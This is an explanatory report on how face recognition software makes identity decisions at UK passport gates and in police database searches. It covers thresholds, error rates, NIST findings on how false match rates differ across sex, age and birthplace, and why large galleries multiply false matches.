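# Unequal Errors and Human Deference in Automated Identity Decisions

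## How does a machine decide who someone is, and how can it be wrong?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, benefit offices to check people who claim online, police forces to look for suspects, and shops to spot customers they have banned. The software does one of two jobs. In *verification*, or one-to-one comparison, it checks whether a person is who they claim to be, such as the holder of a particular passport. In *identification*, or one-to-many search, it compares a person's image with a database of many people, called the *gallery*, and the person need not have claimed any identity.

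In either job, the software may match photographs of two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. The passport gate is a convenient example of how both mistakes arise, because the whole process takes a few seconds and happens mostly without an official.

### From photograph to decision

The UK has more than 290 automated passport gates at 15 air and rail ports, according to the government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*. A traveller puts her passport on a reader, which retrieves the portrait stored on the passport's chip. A camera then takes a picture of her face.

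That picture has to be good enough for the software to work reliably. Grother (2026) calls the range of suitable conditions a "capture envelope" in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms. The head should turn no more than about 5 degrees sideways, up or down, and tilt no more than about 8 degrees towards a shoulder. Blur, shadow, closed eyes and sunglasses all move a picture towards the edge of the envelope or outside it.

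Next the software finds the face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, the *template*, and does the same for the portrait from the chip. The network holds no record of this traveller. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that developers train it on large sets of labelled photographs until it can extract identity-related information from faces that are usually new to it. Finally, the software compares the two templates and produces a *similarity score*.

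Each algorithm scores on its own scale, so a score can be interpreted only by knowing how often comparisons of different people reach it on that algorithm. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than 5 in 10 million comparisons of different people would score that high on the same algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match the photographs, even though its score of 0.562 was higher than 0.4118.

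The system declares a match if the score is at or above a *threshold*, and no match if it is below. The system's owner, not the algorithm, sets the threshold, and Grother describes the choice as a way of implementing a policy. UK gates also run biographical and security checks, according to *Border Force letter about eGates* by Dann, chief operating officer of the agency that staffs the border. If everything clears, the barrier opens. Eligible foreign visitors obtain permission to enter by passing through, under the rules in the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order* (2026).

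### Counting the errors

Testers measure errors on pairs of images for which they already know the correct answer. A *mated pair* is two images of the same person, and a *non-mated pair* is images of two different people. If 3 of 1,000 mated pairs score below the threshold, the *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is 0.3%. If 1 of 10,000 non-mated pairs reaches the threshold, the *false match rate* (FMR) is 0.01%. At the gate, FNMR measures how often the system turns away honest travellers, and FMR measures how often it accepts impostors who present somebody else's passport.

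Searches need separate error rates because each search involves many comparisons. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match. If 2 of 1,000 such searches return a match, the FPIR is 0.2%. The *false negative identification rate* (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them. If 15 of 1,000 such searches fail, the FNIR is 1.5%. A search can also return the wrong person alongside the right one, or instead of the right one. FPIR generally rises as the gallery grows, because each added face might resemble the person being searched for.

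Each of these error rates has its own denominator, so none of them is the share of all decisions that are wrong. For example, the European Union's Entry/Exit System is a database that registers the border crossings of visitors from outside the bloc. Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system* gives its accuracy limits for face verification as an FNMR below 1% with the FMR set to 0.05%. A system just inside those limits would wrongly reject nearly 10,000 of every million honest travellers. If 100 impostors turned up with strangers' passports, the expected number of false matches would be 0.05. Grother and colleagues write that impostors almost never attempt some access checks, and that the FNMR is the only rate of much interest there.

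But that calculation makes the gate look more secure than it is, because it assumes that an impostor picks a passport at random. A sensible impostor looks for a photograph that resembles him. Grother notes that Apple puts the FMR of its Face ID phone lock at about one in a million but warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Morphs, which blend two people's faces into a single picture, are another problem. If an accomplice obtains a genuine passport with a morph, both people resemble the portrait on the chip, so a low FMR measured on ordinary photographs offers little reassurance.

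### Moving the threshold

No threshold can avoid both errors when the scores of mated and non-mated pairs overlap. They overlap because some strangers look alike and some people no longer look much like their old photographs. In an invented example, 10,000 pairs of each kind are scored from 0 to 100. The non-mated scores form a bell curve centred on 30 and the mated scores form one centred on 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. Non-mated pairs that score above the threshold are false matches, and mated pairs that score below it are false non-matches. The counts are roughly as follows.

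| Threshold | False non-matches per 10,000 mated pairs | False matches per 10,000 non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 | 1,587 |
| 50 | 228 | 228 |
| 60 | 1,587 | 13 |

Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more honest people, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold that no pair could reach would produce no false matches but would reject everybody. In searches, too, FPIR falls and FNIR rises as the threshold goes up.

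Both kinds of error fall together only if the humps move further apart, which takes a better algorithm or better photographs. With centres at 20 and 80, a threshold of 50 would give about 13 errors of each kind. Real humps are much further apart. Grother charts a decade of falling FNMR with the threshold set so high that only one non-mated pair in a million is wrongly matched.

A poor image can raise the score between two different people as well as lower the score between two images of the same person. Grother shows an image of 32 by 24 pixels, far smaller than any passport portrait, that produces a high score against a different person. Grother also shows a case in which both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera. So an operator who assumes that a poor image can only cause a rejection will sometimes be wrong.

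According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of biometric systems use one fixed threshold regardless of the camera, lighting or person. A group will therefore have more false matches if the similarity scores between different people in that group tend to be high.

### When there is no score

FNMR and FMR measure errors only in completed comparisons, and sometimes no comparison can be made. The camera may get no usable picture (*failure to capture*), or an agency may be unable to make a usable reference record (*failure to enrol*). For this reason, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), which sets the Entry/Exit limits, deals with failure to enrol separately from accuracy.

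The false non-match rate (FNMR) can be much lower than the share of honest travellers sent to an officer. Suppose 1,000 honest travellers approach a bank of gates and 20 never get as far as a comparison. The software wrongly rejects 10 of the remaining 980. The FNMR is 10 in 980, about 1%, but 30 of the 1,000 travellers, or 3%, end up in front of an officer.

A closed gate also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The official list of causes in *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* includes damaged chips, faulty gates, missing travel permissions and questions about a child's relationship to the accompanying adult. It groups a changed appearance, a hat left on and a failure to look at the screen under "identification error". Neal (2024), reporting as the UK's independent chief inspector of borders, found in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* that gates were still referring some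 people who had since been granted permission to remain, because old entries in Home Office systems had not been corrected. A port's referral rate is therefore a poor guide to how well its face recognition works.

### Four degrees of automation

How much an error matters depends partly on whether a person can review it. Most systems handle human review in one of four ways.

The ranked candidate list is the least automated type of search. An investigator submits a photograph and the software returns the most similar faces in the gallery, however weak the resemblance. Grother gives an example with eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. Because the threshold is effectively zero, a search for someone who is not in the gallery still fills the list, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% by design. A human sees every candidate on the list and has to decide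 which, if any, is the person, but does not see a true match that ranks too low to be included. Home Office (2026) guidance sets out how UK immigration officers can request a search of this general type from counter-fraud staff at the passport office, who search its store of applicants' photographs.

In the second arrangement, the system applies a threshold and a human confirms each match before anyone acts. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the top candidate on Grother's list. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, can work this way. The Home Office procedure for its Immigration Enforcement teams provides for an operator and an engagement officer, which allows human judgment between an alert and a stop. People see all the matches, true and false, but not the misses, because a wanted person who scores below the threshold walks past without an alert.

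The passport gate is the third arrangement, and it reverses the second. The gate lets through anyone the system accepts. Dann's letter confirms that an officer must manually check any passenger it does not accept. The officer therefore sees both the impostors the software caught and the false non-matches, which the officer can correct. False matches never reach the officer, because the gate handles them as correct matches and lets those people through.

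In Britain, ePassport gates may not accept passengers unless both a referrals officer and a monitoring officer are present, according to operating procedures quoted in *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022). The monitoring officer supervises the gates on a screen and has some power to intervene, but the barrier normally opens automatically, without waiting for that officer to approve the match. The working conditions are also not good for spotting false matches by eye. Guidance recommends 30 minutes of continuous monitoring and an hour at most, but staff told the inspectors that stints of two or three hours were not uncommon, and in 2023 inspectors again saw officers exceed the limit.

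Neal also reports that Home Office records contain few cases of a gate letting someone through in error, and that most of these were due to gate failure. This is weak evidence about false matches, because staff can notice and log a barrier that sticks open, but an impostor whom the software accepts leaves a record of an ordinary crossing.

The far end is *lights-out* operation, in which the system acts on its own decision and no human reviews either outcome. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face works this way, as does an unstaffed door that admits anyone whose face matches an enrolled identity. A person wrongly refused at least knows about it and can usually try again.

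### Gates without passports

For three weeks in October 2025, Border Force tested a change to the third arrangement at Manchester Airport. According to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*, existing gates matched British passport holders' faces against government databases without a passport being placed on the reader. Travellers the gates did not recognise still went to an officer. Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, spoke of considerably shorter processing times and said the intention was for almost everybody to eventually use some sort of gate.

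Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates* (2026) reported on 8 October that UK airports had started to introduce contactless e-gates. Burt (2026), in *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*, reported that gates were working at East Midlands Airport and that expansion across the country was due by early 2027. By 3 November, the government's travel guide listed contactless passage as available at participating airports to every nationality eligible for the ordinary gates.

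Removing the passport changes what the software compares. A passport on the reader supplies a claimed identity, which the software verifies. Without one, the system must get the claim from somewhere else or search a gallery. Ministers and officials speak of "verifying" identity, but Biometric Update's account of matching against databases sounds more like identification. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) tested algorithms for one-to-many search in a similar setting, airport transit. If the new gates do search, the relevant error rates are the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR), and an honest traveller could pass through under another person's record.

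The reference photograph changes as well. In *About Face*, written before the trial, the immigration lawyers Guild and Barclay explain that the photograph on the chip is replaced by one on file from a visa or travel authorisation or, for British citizens, from their passport application. They doubt that the files are fit for this. They cite press reports of 76,000 people whose entries in a Home Office database had wrong names, photographs or immigration status, and the case of a woman whose digital immigration record showed her husband's face. A gate that compared her with that record would correctly find that the faces didn't match, and would turn her away even though the record was hers.

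## How much do error rates differ between groups of people?

False match rates differ between groups far more than false non-match rates do. The best evidence comes from NIST, which runs developers' algorithms on government photographs that the developers never see. One algorithm it tested was more than 200 times as likely to falsely match two Nigerian women over 65 as two Polish men aged 20 to 35. The false non-match rate, which is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest person, usually varies between groups by a factor of less than three.

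### The 2019 study

Most later arguments start from the study that Grother and colleagues published in December 2019. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa portraits, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The first three collections mostly met photographic standards, but the border pictures did not because checkpoints allow little time or control over the surroundings.

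The records gave people's sex and age, but only the mugshot records gave race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth. They included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, so that birthplace would be a reasonable stand-in for race.

False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by factors below 3, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm. The groups with the highest and lowest rates also changed with the photographs.

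| Photographs | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application portraits | Highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians; slightly lower for South Asians and Central Americans; lowest for Eastern Europeans | Too low to compare groups reliably |
| Mugshots | Highest for American Indians; raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
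| Border pictures | Not a headline result | Generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |

Error rates also varied by sex and age. For most algorithms and collections, women had false match rates two to five times those of men. False match rates were also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults, in the visa portraits as well as the other collections. Women aged 65 to 99 often had the highest false match rates of all, according to an annex to the study (NIST, 2019). False non-match rates in the mugshots were often higher for women and younger people, but with too many exceptions to support a general rule.

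Some algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than those on white faces. The US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) adds that some of these algorithms have raised false match rates for white people.

Because of this variety, Grother and colleagues refused to average their results across algorithms. They compared averaging them to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A passport gate normally runs one algorithm, so its users are affected by that algorithm's gap in error rates.

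### Why everyone has to face the same threshold

A study can show no gap in error rates between groups even when there is one at the passport gate. Suppose the invented scores from the passport-gate example, centred on 30 for non-mated pairs and 70 for mated pairs, belong to group A. In group B, the algorithm scores every pair five points higher, whether the two images show the same person or different people.

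| Group and threshold | False matches per 10,000 non-mated pairs | False non-matches per 10,000 mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Group A at 60 | 13 | 1,587 |
| Group B at 60 | 62 | 668 |
| Group B at 65 | 13 | 1,587 |

At the shared threshold of 60, group B has nearly five times as many false matches as group A and fewer than half as many false non-matches. If a researcher instead gave group B a threshold of 65 to equalize the false match rates, the false non-match rates would also be equal. The researcher would then report no difference between the groups, even though the gate uses 60 for everyone.

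Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies make this mistake by comparing groups' false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate. This is part of why they discount a study by El Khiyari and a co-author that found better accuracy for men, the elderly and white people. They also describe a real case similar to the invented one. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology tested four algorithms on mugshots and found more false matches, but fewer false non-matches, among African Americans than among white people. Anyone who looked only at the false non-matches would have concluded that the software worked better for African Americans.

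The measured false match rate depends as much on the choice of non-mated pairs as on the threshold. Random pairs often put a man with a woman, or a teenager with a pensioner, and most algorithms easily tell such people apart. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security found that pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false match rate roughly a hundredfold. Pairs matched this way are a more useful test for a gate, since few impostors would choose the passport of someone of the wrong sex or age.

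Matching also explains how a group's false match rate can exceed the rate a system's owner expected from the threshold. For some of its 2019 comparisons, NIST chose the threshold that produced a false match rate of 0.003% on a set of mugshot pairs, then applied it to every group in other photographs. Because the pairs were different, any particular group's rate could differ from 0.003%.

### Why the two gaps have different causes

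False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a regularly updated web page of results, describes two ways poor photography can create a gap between groups. Too little light can hide detail in dark skin, and too much can wash it out in fair skin. A camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people photographs their faces from below or above. In both cases the new picture looks less like the stored one, which lowers the similarity score.

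The 2019 results fit this explanation. American police mugshots follow standards that NIST began developing for the FBI in the late 1990s, with explicit attention to both dark and light skin. Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in those photographs, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others in the poorly controlled border pictures. Grother and colleagues attribute this difference to image quality.

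The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two collections contained different people, and one recorded race while the other recorded birthplace. The researchers also warn that the mugshot ranking may partly reflect how many years separated each person's photographs, because ageing strongly affects false non-matches. Still, the application portraits suggest the same thing. They were good photographs, and their false non-match rates were so low that the team struggled to measure any gap between groups.

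Better photographs do much less to reduce false matches. An algorithm can still give a high similarity score to two sharp, evenly lit portraits of different people. Twins are an extreme case, but this can also happen across a whole group. *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, a set of slides (Grother, 2022), calls the differences in false match rate "massive even in cooperative images", meaning pictures of people who pose for the camera.

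A likely reason is the training data. If few of the photographs used to train a network show members of a group, the network has few examples of how those members differ and may give them similar templates. NIST names this under-representation as a possible cause.

The Chinese algorithms are the best evidence in the NIST study that training data affects these error rates. If East Asian faces were simply harder for software to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had trouble with them too. But Grother and colleagues did not see the training data, and used a developer's location as a rough guide to it. They trained no algorithms themselves and did not try to establish causes. The Chinese results also concern only differences by origin, and do not explain why women have more false matches with most algorithms.

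The study also did not measure skin tone, so its results by origin do not show that darker skin causes false matches. The high rates for East Asians make skin tone a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

### Gaps in newer algorithms

In a June 2026 talk, Grother showed figures for an algorithm that the developer Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. Each comparison paired two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, and all comparisons used the same threshold. The last column below converts the rates into expected counts.

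| People compared | False match rate | False matches in 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 | 139 |

The rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the Polish men. Birthplace accounts for only part of that difference. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rates for some West African and South-East Asian countries reached about 1 in 1,600, roughly ten times the Polish rate. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from comparing older women, rather than young men, with the Polish men.

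Even among Polish men, the false match rate was above the nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000 used to set the threshold. But when the software compared young men from Poland with young men from Ghana, the rate was about one in a million or lower. The risk of a false match is therefore concentrated among people who share an origin, which an overall rate does not show.

Verihubs' *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a guide from a company that sells identity checks, reports a still wider gap. It attributes the figures to NIST report 8429, the 2022 report on ways of summarising these differences. At a threshold that gave Polish men aged 35 to 50 a false match rate of 1 in 25,000, Nigerian women aged 65 and over had a rate of roughly 1 in 35, about 700 times as high. The guide is a second-hand source and does not name the algorithm, so the result is better read as an example than as typical.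 Grother's own numbers do make a gap that large believable.

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee similar error rates across groups. Grother raised this issue using an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. On the same slide, he noted that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, but the highest rate in the grid for CloudWalk's was about 1 in 150, more than 200 times the nominal rate.

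The main public source for comparing many algorithms is the table on NIST's running page, last updated on 5 March 2025. To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality frontal portraits at a threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. It divides people into 50 groups by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and lists each algorithm's best and worst groups.

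The false non-match figures come from a different test, which compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration with high-quality reference portraits, at a stricter threshold with an overall false match rate of 0.001%. These figures are also broken down only by region of birth. Fifty narrow groups are more likely to include an extreme value than a few broad regions, so part of the difference between the two ratios can come from the grouping alone.

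### Three ways to summarise a gap

With 50 groups, a buyer needs a way to compare algorithms without reading every rate. NIST's table includes several summary measures. To illustrate the main ones, suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1, 2, 4 and 32 of every 100,000 non-mated pairs in four invented groups.

The *worst-to-best ratio* divides the highest rate by the lowest. Here it is 32 divided by 1, or 32. The ratio is easy to understand but ignores the two groups in the middle.

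*Worst over geometric mean* divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. It suits error rates that span powers of ten, because one very large rate raises it less than it raises an ordinary average. For rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32, the product is 256 and the geometric mean is 4, so the measure is 32 divided by 4, or 8. A value of 1 would mean that all the groups had the same rate.

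The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, reflects the differences between all the groups. NIST describes it as the mean absolute difference between groups divided by the mean rate, and the usual formula then halves the result. The four groups form 16 ordered pairs, counting each group paired with itself. The average difference across these pairs is 11.875 and the mean rate is 9.75, so the coefficient is 11.875 divided by twice 9.75, or about 0.61. Zero would mean that all the groups had the same rate, and the maximum for four groups is 0.75.

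Two more invented algorithms expose the weaknesses of all three measures.

| False matches per 100,000 in the four groups | Worst-to-best ratio | Worst over geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 32 | 32 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 0.1, 2, 4, 32 | 320 | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| 10, 20, 40, 320 | 32 | 8 | 0.61 |

The second algorithm is better than the first for one group and the same for the rest, but it looks less fair on every measure. The third makes ten times as many errors as the first in every group, but it looks exactly as fair as the first. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST was concerned about results like these, where an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group looks worse than one that is less accurate for everybody.

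The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's is undefined when the best group's rate is zero. Howard (2022), presenting a draft international standard for these measurements, listed the treatment of zero error rates as an outstanding question. A small test may also find no errors in a group whose true rate is low but not zero, which would make the ratio depend on chance and sample size.

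In 2022, NIST's leading candidate for measuring these differences was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Biometric Update reported that almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this measure for false non-matches, but from slightly over 6 to over 300 for false matches. Since the lowest group's rate cannot be above the geometric mean, every algorithm in those July 2022 results had a false match rate more than six times as high for its worst group as for its best.

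Later reports suggest that large ratios remain common. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reports that false match rates in NIST's continuing tests are often more than 100 times as high for the worst group as for the best. Developers also differ a great deal. In June 2024 the developer Paravision used NIST's results to compare itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest overall false non-match rates. Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* reports that the next-best vendor's worst-group false match rate was more than five times Paravision's.

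### Are the gaps negligible in the best algorithms?

Industry groups say that critics exaggerate these differences, and they are right on one point. A widely quoted error rate of about 35% for darker-skinned women comes from the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, which the National Academies explain tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female. That software does not compare two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person, so the figure can't be used to estimate error rates at a passport gate.

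The industry defends face recognition itself mainly by citing low absolute error rates. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the trade body Security Industry Association, describes the differences in the most accurate technologies as "undetectable" and stresses that nearly all false match rates were below 1%. A February 2020 version counted only 4 of 116 algorithms with a false match rate above 1% for any group it considered, and gave an example with rates of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women (Security Industry Association, 2020).

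Those rates are small, but they differ by a factor of four. The ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall, while the number of errors depends on the absolute rate and the number of comparisons. If only a few impostors try a gate, there may be hardly any extra false matches even when the ratio is large.

The industry's 1% limit for false matches is lenient. It is more than 300 times the nominal rate of 0.003% in NIST's table, and 20 times the European Union's limit for its Entry/Exit System. Small rates matter even more in searches. Grother's figure for older Nigerian women, 1 in 72 or 1.4%, exceeds even the industry's limit.

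Grother and colleagues used the word "undetectable" for false positive differences in one-to-many search algorithms from some developers. They did not apply it to the one-to-one algorithms in the same study. Biometric Update's *US AI advisory wants more disclosure on facial recognition use* quotes a later assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The office found very little variation in false negative rates among the best systems, but said that differences in false positive rates had decreased and still remained.

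The industry's case is stronger for false non-matches. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites false non-match rates under 1% for both Black women and white men with the best algorithms. The worst algorithms had rates as high as 99%. Choosing a bad algorithm can therefore harm honest users of any group far more than the gap between groups in a good one. According to Verihubs, NIST's 2022 report also found that false non-match rates varied more between algorithms than between groups.

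Claims of equal false match rates depend heavily on which groups the company compares. Corsight, another developer, announced in 2022 that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups. Biometric Update compared that announcement with the company's scores in NIST's July results. The highest false non-match rate for any group was 1.01 times the geometric mean across groups, which is almost perfect parity. The highest false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean, so the equality Corsight reported among a few broad groups evidently did not extend to all the narrower ones.

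Idemia made a similar claim a few weeks later. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported near-identical false match rates between groups, and the company called its algorithm more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. That may well be a real improvement, but to judge it, a buyer would need to know the false match rate for the worst group, how narrowly the groups were defined, and the threshold used.

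### What the tests leave out

NIST's tests use existing photographs, so they miss difficulties a traveller may have in getting a usable one taken. Grother and colleagues did not measure failures to enrol, how hard people found a system to use, or the effect of different cameras. For instance, a camera with too narrow a view could crop a tall person's head, and software might reject the picture before making any comparison.

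Error rates can also differ between groups in other software used for identity checks. The National Academies cite a passport photograph checker in New Zealand that in 2016 prompted an applicant of Asian descent to open his eyes. They also say fraud-detection software might mistake long hair beside a face for the edge of a screen held up to the camera. Neither mistake would count as a false non-match in NIST's table.

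Experiments with live volunteers show how much the equipment can matter. Grother and colleagues summarise a study of 525 people by Cook and others, in which different cameras produced markedly different pictures of the same person. When two images of the same person were compared, scores were also lower on average for people who identified as Black or African American. The gaps also depended on the time between images. Women had lower scores than men when the images were taken years apart, but the pattern was different for images taken on the same day. A system that checks passengers against pictures taken that morning could therefore have different gaps from a gate that uses ten-year-old passports.

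NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance video or photographs from the web, so its results are most relevant to portraits and border pictures like those it tested, and much less relevant to footage from a shop's ceiling camera. Many of the algorithms were prototypes, and developers may since have changed the versions they sell. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to test the algorithm they actually use, with their own images.

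Birthplace is an imperfect substitute for race or ancestry. It is useful for border systems, where passengers carry passports from particular countries. But grouping people by birthplace would not put a woman born in London to Nigerian parents in a sample that reflects her ancestry, and the mugshot category "Asian" covers people from very different places. The researchers chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration to make birthplace more informative, but this makes the results harder to apply to cities where many people's families came from elsewhere.

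## Why do searches of large databases multiply false matches?

A search compares one face with every face in the database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million, a passport gate will wrongly accept about one in a million impostors who pick a passport at random. At the same threshold, a search of a million people for someone who isn't among them will return at least one wrong person about 63% of the time.

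### From one comparison to many

Suppose the software searches for a person who is not in a gallery of N people. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N avoid one is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. Otherwise the search returns at least one wrong person, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

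FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

FPIR is roughly equal to N × FMR when N × FMR is much smaller than 1. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides about its one-to-many tests, gives both versions of the formula. N × FMR is the expected number of false matches per search, which exceeds FPIR because a search that returns two wrong people counts as two false matches but only one false positive search. The table uses an FMR of one in a million.

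| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The size of the gallery therefore matters as much as the quality of the algorithm. An airline that checks boarding passengers against the few hundred people booked on a flight has a much easier task than a police force that searches millions of photographs. Owners usually respond to a growing gallery by raising the threshold. To keep FPIR steady while the gallery grows tenfold, the owner needs a threshold that cuts the FMR to one tenth of its previous value, which also increases misses.

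The number of false matches also depends on the number of searches. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000, so if 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino should expect about five false alarms. If the system also detects one real cheat that day, five of the six alerts are wrong, even though it correctly raised no alert for 99.95% of the honest visitors. Staff would have to work out which alert was real, and NIST suggests they might take more photographs or look at the visitor's car and companions.

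By the same arithmetic, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which some people think is too small to worry about, would give the casino nearly 500 false alarms a day.

### Three things that decide who gets falsely matched

The casino example assumes one FMR for everybody, which is unrealistic given the gaps between groups. Grother allows for this by multiplying three things: how many searches the system runs for people in each group, how often members of one group falsely match members of another, and how many people from each group are in the gallery. He writes the calculation as

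NFP = pᵀ FMR g

where NFP is the expected number of false positives, p lists the searches by group, and g lists the gallery members by group. FMR is now a grid with a rate for every pair of groups.

In his example, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women falsely match at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and two different men at a rate of 1 in 10 million. Women never match men. The system runs 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are in the gallery.

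| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| FMR within the group | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| N × FMR | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

The full formula gives about 181 for the women, because 0.2 is a little too large for the approximation to be accurate, and still gives 8 for the men. The gallery has a quarter as many women as men, but the women's FMR is 100 times the men's, so the approximation gives women 25 times as many false positives.

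A gap can also appear when the algorithm has the same FMR for both groups. Suppose the FMR is one in a million within group A and within group B, people from different groups never match, and the gallery holds 80,000 people from A and 20,000 from B. Someone from A who is not in the gallery then has about an 8% chance of falsely matching somebody in it, compared with 2% for someone from B.

But the people in the gallery face a different risk. Each of them is compared once per search, so after 1,000 searches for people from their own group, a member of either group has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match. Adding more people from A to the gallery doesn't change that risk, but running 4,000 searches for people from A raises it to about 1 in 250 for each enrolled member of A. If police arrest members of one group more often and also search for them more often, both effects work against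 that group.

### What NIST found in real searches

NIST measured these differences in a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. It searched the gallery with good-quality portraits from immigration applications. For each algorithm, it chose the threshold that gave Eastern European women an FPIR of 0.2%, then used that threshold for everyone.

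In Grother's June 2026 slides, one algorithm has an FPIR of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men, a roughly 80-fold difference. Both figures count matches with someone of the same sex and region. The slide labels the second figure an FMR, but the chart plots FPIR, and NIST's own copy labels it correctly. False positives between groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group.

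Part of that gap comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 Eastern European men. By the approximation, 5.5 times as many people to match would multiply FPIR by 5.5, which leaves a factor of about 15 for the algorithm itself.

A gallery with unequal numbers from each group can also understate differences in FPIR between groups. NIST reports an FPIR for West African women about 19 times that for Eastern European women, but the gallery held only 10,675 West African women and 27,994 Eastern European women. With equal numbers, the factor would be nearer 50. NIST therefore warns against applying its FPIR figures to other galleries, though they are useful for comparing algorithms on this one. Algorithms varied widely. One had an FPIR for East Asian women about 200 times that for Eastern European women, while in another no group's FPIR was more than three times that for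 Eastern European women.

### Algorithms that break the formula

Some algorithms keep FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the formula fails for them. NIST describes two designs that depart from it.

Some developers adjust the scores after comparing the face with everyone in the gallery. In NIST's illustration, the adjustment raises the top score from 9.810 to 10.000, and lowers the second from 6.626 to 5.026 and the third from 6.023 to 4.823. The score for two photographs then also depends on who else is in the gallery.

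Other developers arrange the templates in a structure such as a graph, so the software can find similar faces without comparing the new face with every template. This makes searches faster, but deleting somebody from the gallery may no longer be simple.

A constant FPIR can still be high, and it can differ between groups. But it does mean that a buyer can't predict how a search system will behave from one-to-one results alone. NIST advises testing searches separately.

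### The test of Britain's police database

British police use face search mainly to identify people in pictures from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described below, police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Each search returns possible matches, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check.

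The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is the first detailed public account of how this software's errors vary between groups. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The report is dated October 2025, and the Home Office published it that December.

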